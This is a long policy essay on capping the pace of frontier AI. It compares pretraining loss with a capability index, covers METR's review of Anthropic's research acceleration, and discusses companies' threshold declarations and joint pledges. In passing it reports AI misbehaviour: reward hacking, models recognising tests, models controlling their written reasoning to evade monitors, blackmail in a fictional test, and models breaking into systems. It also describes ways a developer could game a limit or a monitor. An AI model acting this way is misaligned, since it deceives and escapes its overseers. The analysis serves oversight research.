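This extrapolation relies on a few models from a period of less than a year. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the rapid fall may be a one-time recovery and could soon slow down. Pachocki gives a partly similar explanation, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to AI helping with the research, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully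 to the design of the most recent models.

The data may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it has little test text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the curve. A common limit would need a test large enough to settle such doubts, since OpenAI's best internal model is only about 0.03 from the window.

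### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's figures in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

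According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and stayed there for the next two versions of Sonnet. In 2026 it fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's figures are far below OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that its models predict text better.

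Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. He compares loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. His figures, as reported by 机器之心, use Anthropic's internal version of the index. The table shows them beside Epoch AI's public scores, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

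| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0 to 139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |

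GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 20 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is clearly less capable. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The ranges of public scores for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap, which supports Kaplan's argument without relying on Anthropic's own tests.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Over the same period, the company's public score on the index rose from 125.8 to 152.0. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss might not have slowed this progress at all.

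A defender of loss could answer that GPT-4.5 had more potential than o3. If OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning, it would probably have become the stronger model, and Pachocki wants to limit potential because companies can turn it into capability later. This is a good reason to examine a model with low loss closely, but it doesn't justify relaxing about a model with high loss. Faisal quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

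The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses gains made outside pretraining, and he proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan's examples are evidence against a limit based on loss alone.

Loss is still a better guide than the computing power used in training, which several laws use to decide which models to regulate. Caputo warned early against relying on computing power in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), when companies were turning from larger pretraining runs to other ways of improving their models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report on Kaplan's post, says that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws.

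### A score built from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures what finished models can do, so it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. It combines benchmarks because any single one soon becomes too easy. On MMLU, a widely used exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 86.4 percent and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answers can't score much above 93 percent, and the exam no longer shows which models are better once they reach that level.

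Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index with financial support from Google DeepMind. It treats each model as having a capability C and each benchmark as having a difficulty D, and expects a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

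This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easier one, model A scores 50 percent and model B scores 88 percent, which puts B two units above A. On the harder one, B scores 12 percent and model C scores 50 percent, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although A would have scored only about 2 percent on the harder benchmark and C about 98 percent on the easier one.

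Epoch AI then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Equal increases in score needn't mean equal gains in ability. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. A rule that allowed each new model to score five points more than the last could therefore permit very different increases in danger.

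The scores are also quite uncertain. If companies had agreed to act at 140, o3-mini would have crossed the threshold with a score of 141.0, but its range runs from 135.7 to 142.8. Its developer could argue that the model crossed the threshold by chance. A rule could avoid this argument by stating in advance whether the best estimate or the top of the range counts.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have to use the same version of the index for their scores to be comparable. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, even though they are close for the models in the table. According to 机器之心, Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's only in the configuration available to the public.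 This could make rival models look weaker than they are.

The two measures can disagree about when progress is accelerating. Epoch AI found that the best public score began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but according to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the index. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. An industry-wide trend could therefore hide a sudden advance at one company.

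For many dangers, neither number is enough. A model could be mediocre at most tasks but very good at helping someone design a pathogen, and a single score for general ability would hide this. A limit on general ability can give early warning of unknown dangers, but companies would still need specific tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

### How a company could stay under a limit

Companies normally want their models to look as capable as possible, so researchers worry about developers training models on the test questions. Under a limit, a company instead gains by making its model look weaker than it is. Kaplan argues that this is much easier to do when the limit is based on loss than when it is based on an index of abilities.

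According to 机器之心, he gives several examples. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which lowers its loss. A company could change this schedule. It could also train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token, or use test text in a different format from the training text. Each change would raise the measured loss without necessarily making the finished model worse. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.70 and a normal training run would end at 0.69. A company that stopped the final adjustments early might record 0.705 and make up the difference through reinforcement learning.

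Once a company has a reason to prefer training methods with a higher loss, its researchers may develop those methods further without intending to cheat. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company gives up nothing by reporting a worse figure.

Kaplan thinks the index is harder to manipulate because its benchmarks resemble what customers pay for. A company that wants a low score must either sell a worse product or misreport its results, and an auditor is more likely to notice a false report. This argument works well for released models but is weaker for internal ones, which have no customers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models in November that were stronger than anything they sold. A company could report a low score for such a model by testing it with little time to reason or without useful tools. This kind of weak elicitation also affects tests of dangerous capabilities.

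Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining could change how companies train models for the worse. They might apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, or move some next-token prediction into that later stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and an error in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue points instead of what its developers want.

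As evidence, Kaplan gives results from automated tests for misbehaviour in four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. IT之家 lists scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim directly. That would require giving similar pretrained models different amounts of reinforcement learning and checking which behaved worse.

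OpenAI also has some evidence for its side, having found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to, but he argues that the models companies use as monitors will also improve. Neither company has shown which effect is larger, so it is unclear whether limiting pretraining would make models safer or less safe overall.

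### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

Companies can also compare models by testing each other's. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so the other could complete its tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

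Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini generally behaved as well as its own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users.

OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, made up facts or schemed against their developers. On questions designed to reveal invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more errors. Which company's models did better depends on whether wrong answers are judged worse than refusals, so companies that share a test also need to agree on how to score it.

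The exercise showed that close competitors can inspect each other's models and publish findings that don't always favour the inspector. But it mostly measured how the models behave, not whether they had reached a dangerous level of capability. The companies didn't aim for an exact comparison, partly because each knew its own models much better. The models were also already public, so the results couldn't affect their release, and the companies hadn't agreed on what should happen after a bad result.

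Anyone with access to a released model, including a rival or an external evaluator, could check the company's score on the index by rerunning the benchmarks. Loss is much harder to check, because customers normally get the finished model rather than the pretrained one and can't see the probability a model gives to every token. Rivals would therefore seldom detect a breach of a limit on loss unless evaluators could work inside the companies.

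### What a usable measure needs

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out requirements for a related rule, which would restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The rule should slow progress, keep working when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how it applies. They would also rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

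Using loss and an index together, with either one able to trigger action, would better meet the same requirements. A limit on loss would have caught GPT-4.5, and a limit on the index would have caught o3. A company that made its loss look worse to avoid the limit would still have to keep its index score down, and it might lose customers as a result. Using both measures would cause more false alarms, so the first response could be more testing, with a halt only if the tests found a serious danger or the company couldn't monitor the model.

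Kaplan's alternative is a broader combination of this kind, which would keep loss as an early warning and add a measure of ability after all training, such as the index. Companies would also test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that work still involves people. This tracking may be the most difficult part, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

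Using more measures leaves fewer gaps, but the measures can disagree. If each company can give more weight to the result it prefers, it can again explain away crossing a threshold. An agreement should therefore set the rule for combining results before anyone sees them. It should also fix the version of the index, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so adding models or benchmarks can change existing scores. To compare loss, companies would need to test on the same text, use a measure such as bits per byte, and finish pretraining in a standard way before the test.

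Choosing the test text is also difficult. If OpenAI supplied its own code, rivals could reasonably object that the test favoured OpenAI's models in one respect and made them look closer to the limit in another. An external evaluator could instead collect private text of several kinds and test every company's models on it. The companies wouldn't have to exchange code or publish exact results.

The evaluator would need access before release. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it to advance their AI research. Without this wait, a company could already be using a model to help build its successor by the time an evaluator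 found that the model had passed the limit.

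## Cases in which a company judged its own model

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On 5 November, almost twelve weeks later, METR published its finding that the report understated the acceleration. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models. METR described its access to the company's data as unprecedented, so this case shows more than most about how a developer judges itself.

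### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research that its models can reach in either of two ways. They could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, probably because of automated research. Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year. It compares progress with both the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

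Doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would mean making two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), in one year. If computing power still grew only threefold that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, an improvement that normally takes three years.

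In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report had not adequately supported this rating. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

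The next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes it as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, which appeared more powerful than its best public one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release the model but wasn't slowing development broadly. Keeping a model private does little to address this threshold, because the developer's own staff can still use it to speed up AI research.

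thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judged that Anthropic's report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. But readers could not compare the company's account of its research speed with the internal data.

### What METR found inside the company

METR's staff began their assessment on 12 August, two days before the August report came out, and worked on it until 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop progress from speeding up further.

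thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists what they could see. Anthropic gave them scores for internal models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR were, in METR's view, the people who knew most about measuring the acceleration.

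METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

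The estimates in Anthropic's own system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, had been lower:

| Source | Estimated rate compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| METR, from all its evidence | About 2 times |

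Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's index figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports when Anthropic finished training these models: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Mythos. A rival or regulator without access to internal models could therefore have missed the acceleration.

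METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous work contributed less. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's rate of progress. The gap between 12 and 2 is also a reason to distrust a determination based on asking staff, whichever way they answer.

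The 1.9 figure may be too high, because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20 percent higher than METR's baseline, the figure would fall to about 1.6. But the figure could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes underestimated growth in models' real-world abilities. METR's staff disagreed among themselves, though most of those who worked on the project estimated a doubling.

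### Whether the August report understated the acceleration

On the same day, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research. METR had compared the public report with a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

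This is the clearest finding of understatement by an external evaluator in any of these cases, but it doesn't show that Anthropic misled anyone on purpose. In August the company claimed that AI had not made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, which could be true even on METR's later figures. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). A reader could still take Anthropic's statement to mean that the company was well short of its threshold, but the threshold concerns the total rate of progress and requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase.

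Anthropic has given some reason to suspect that its measurement is weak. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in an updated filing for its stock market listing in early November, the company acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. It is harder to tell whether anyone played the acceleration down on purpose. Comparing the public and private versions might reveal what the company knew in August, but readers of the public version can't do that.

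### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their arrangement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them. METR concedes, in a text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

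Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

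The argument about a roadmap is serious, because if a particular training method explains much of the acceleration, publishing it could help every competitor speed up. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic from scrutiny, and outsiders can't tell which passages it removed for which reason. Another evaluator or a government body could read the full text without publishing it. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and argues that Congress should want to see the full report.

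METR's independence also matters because so much depends on its judgement. According to KSL, donations fund METR and it accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It is therefore less dependent on the companies it reviews than the auditors in Gujarat were on the plants, which chose and paid them. But Anthropic invited METR to do its review, and a company that dislikes a review can decline to invite the reviewers back.

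### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's public position changed within about a week. In its early November filing, the company said it might soon reach the threshold but had not identified any current model that exceeded it. On 5 November Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have "already been crossed". On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing again to say the threshold had been met. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

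Under the policy, the threshold applies whether Anthropic observes a doubling or expects one. By basing its declaration on expectation, the company avoided having to say when the acceleration had reached the threshold, or whether it had failed to notice a crossing. There is also a statistical case for relying on expectation, because the index gave a rate of 1.9 with an interval that extended well above and below 2, so the data did not settle whether a doubling had already happened. A company that waited for certainty would declare the threshold met only after running the risk for some time.

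It is unclear how much METR's report influenced the declaration. Anthropic had seen the report before publication, but it was also preparing to sell shares, and investors can sue a company if its filing misleads them. McCandlish had announced on 5 November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. The declaration might have come without the report, perhaps later.

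Declaring the threshold met committed Anthropic to fairly little. GovAI explains that at this threshold the company must pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of intended safety work. The goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic's current policy doesn't require a pause. This case is consistent with GovAI's earlier argument that companies find it easier to declare a threshold crossed when the consequences are lighter. It is also consistent with the worry that such a declaration changes little.

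According to UA.News, Anthropic did not expect that it could safely use Claude to design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. But its commercial interests favoured more automation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the October version of the filing as claiming that the company would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve its own successors. If that reading is right, Anthropic has to judge the danger of something its business plan depends on.

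### Precautionary safeguards in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each declared a possible biological danger, though no common rule required it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it had not established that the model crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it couldn't rule it out. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a *TIME* interview in which Jared Kaplan said that someone could try to make a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

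Anthropic released the model under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, including filters to block help with biological weapons. It also said it had ruled out the need for the next level, AI Safety Level 4. Outsiders could test the released model and try to get around its filters, but they could not repeat the company's internal assessment.

The decision drew criticism for a different reason. In 2023 Anthropic had promised that by the time it reached level 3, it would define level 4, including the tests that would give early warning of it. Obsolete reported that the company had not published those tests when it released Opus 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require level 4. This fairly described the current policy, but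 critics were asking about a promise that the company had removed before it fell due. Anthropic was candid about the danger of Opus 4, but it disclosed the removal much less prominently, in a marked-up document on its website and not in the main summary of changes.

Fifteen months later, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a serious gap in the safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters had not run on platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as more serious than anything else in the report. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, so the risk per conversation was probably lower, but there were a great many conversations. For those eleven months, the safeguards covered less than the public announcement suggested.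 Anthropic deserves credit for
 informing the public, but the case also shows how long such a gap can last without anyone outside the company noticing.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached the company's High threshold for biological and chemical threats, but it treated the system as High as a precaution and released it with additional safeguards.

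Both companies were cautious in the face of uncertainty, although a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could easily have cited the lack of definitive evidence. They had also prepared the public for such an announcement. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* notes that both had warned that their models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make biological weapons. But neither company had to withhold its product as a result, because each released it with safeguards already in place. The two cases are therefore good evidence that a company will declare a possible crossing when it can still launch, but they reveal little about what it will do if the declaration would prevent a launch.

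### A pause that outsiders cannot see

In September 2026, a month after its decision about Astra, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause appears to have been a greater sacrifice than the Astra decision. If the company's account is accurate, the pause is stronger evidence of restraint than the 2025 declarations, because OpenAI gave up time while its rivals continued.

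An outsider can't observe a pause directly. A company can stop one training run while another continues, or move its researchers to designing the next model. It can also call a delay a safety measure when the reasons were technical. Even a real pause leaves little evidence, because the next model might have been late anyway.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, raised a similar objection to a different assurance from Anthropic. After several of its models broke into real computer systems during tests, the company told him that its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in three of the incidents. Casar replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld its logs. Outsiders would have the same problem checking an announced pause, because the records that could confirm it belong to the company.

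Giving evaluators access is the most promising answer so far. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited matters, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Its right to redact the November assessment, a separate project, was much broader. Evaluators with such access could check a claimed pause against records of which training runs were using the company's computers, if their access included those records.

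OpenAI has also given outsiders access, though for a narrower purpose. METR (2026) lists a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October. The results give the public some independent evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, but they can't confirm that the company stopped training in September.

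A unilateral pause is also difficult to repeat. In September Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. But thezvi interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. In its assessment, which covered the weeks before and after Amodei's appeal, METR found that Anthropic was moving at about twice its earlier pace.

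### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also declare that its model has crossed a threshold and then face a dispute about what it must do in response. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution, and added safeguards against misuse by hackers.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI's framework required more safeguards than these. The framework also called for protections against misalignment, in which the model itself acts deceptively or sabotages its developer's work. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken a new California law on safety frameworks by releasing the model without these protections.

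OpenAI answered that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It explained in GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report that it had meant to require the additional protections only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time unsupervised. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy, and the company was confident that it had complied with the law. However, it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on other tests as proxies.

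OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, since a model that can't pursue a goal for long has fewer opportunities to carry out sabotage. The weakest part of its answer is the timing, because OpenAI clarified the rule in the document that accompanied the release, when it already knew which reading would let it release the model as planned. A company that had noticed the ambiguity earlier could have amended its framework before testing the model. OpenAI also seems less cautious about autonomy than about hacking, since it treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason for safeguards but accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

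OpenAI and its critics disagreed only about which safeguards the High rating required, so a common test for cyber capability would not have prevented this dispute. An agreement between companies would therefore need to specify the safeguards as precisely as the threshold and name someone other than the developer to interpret ambiguous passages.

### Models released without a safety report

In two cases from 2025, outsiders had no published judgement to dispute when the model came out. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, weeks before it published information about its safety tests. Google had earlier promised the White House that it would publish reports for all significant new public models. Transformer notes a defence of Google, that the promise did not specifically require a report at release. That may be correct, but a report that arrives weeks late can't help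 anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime. An AI governance expert called the eventual document "meager", according to Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. The company said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need one. The principle is reasonable, since a full report on every minor model would take time away from the more dangerous ones. But OpenAI was judging its own model, and its reasoning holds only if less capable models have nothing important to report. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models that summer, it found GPT-4.1 more likely than o3 to help with harmful requests, although o3 was the more capable model.

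Neither case shows that the company concealed that its model had crossed a threshold. Google may have completed all its tests before the release and been slow to write them up. But for several weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done that, released the model without any tests, or released it after tests that had gone badly. Both companies could have avoided this doubt by publishing a short statement on the day of release that listed the thresholds they had tested and their conclusions.

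A company can publish reports on its models and still test them poorly. Transformer gives the example of a 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering to users. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and Transformer suggests that external experts might have spotted it.

### Crossings that nobody reported

Successfully hidden crossings are missing from these cases, and the effect on the record can be large. Let r be the share of crossings that companies declare, and s the chance that outsiders discover one that a company didn't declare. The share of known crossings that companies declared openly is then

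r / (r + (1 − r)s)

If companies declare 60 percent of crossings and outsiders discover a quarter of the rest, companies will have declared 86 percent of the known cases. If companies declare only 30 percent, the figure is still 63 percent. In the second example, someone who counted the known cases would think companies had declared most crossings, although they had hidden 70 percent of them. These percentages are illustrations, since nobody knows how often AI companies declare crossings or how often outsiders discover the hidden ones.

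The record also makes open companies look worse than secretive ones. Anthropic let METR see its data, which is how we know that its August report understated the company's acceleration. Similar access elsewhere might reveal the same problem, a worse one, or none. Fortune reports that Anthropic faced a backlash in 2025 after disclosing that Claude Opus 4 had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test, and warns that the backlash could make other companies less forthcoming. If openness mainly brings criticism, companies with the most to hide will have the strongest incentive to keep evaluators out.

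Anthropic and OpenAI, which appear in most of these cases, have both treated uncertainty as a reason for safeguards when nobody outside required it, so self-policing doesn't always lead to denial. They have been less reliable about describing the speed of their own research, keeping safeguards running everywhere and settling what a rule means before they need to apply it. METR reviewed Anthropic's account of automated research twice in 2026, and found the argument inadequate in February's report and the acceleration understated in August's. METR was less reassured than Anthropic both times, though two reviews of one company are a small sample.

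A shared threshold with a fixed test date would reduce this selection problem only if outsiders knew which models existed. If developers also had to register every model when its training finished, whether or not they planned to release it, outsiders could count the models that still had no verdict. Under this rule, Anthropic would have registered Models 2, 3 and 4 within weeks of training each one, and the public would have known that three results were due.

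## Promises that companies made together and how far they kept them

Since 2023, AI companies have made three joint pledges to governments about the safety of their most advanced models. A joint pledge can assure each company that its rivals will bear the same burdens, but only if the companies can see that the others are keeping it. So far, the companies have mostly kept the less demanding parts, and none of the pledges contains a shared danger threshold.

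| Pledge | Signatories | Thresholds | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | None | None | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Each company sets its own | February 2025 | Nobody in particular |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 companies | None | First steps by 31 December 2026 | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its board |

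### Eight commitments to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to report publicly on their models, study harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

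The companies agreed to look for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, but the text sets no level of ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. It was also unclear which models the July version covered. It applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which could exempt every company except the leader if the frontier moves with each release. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

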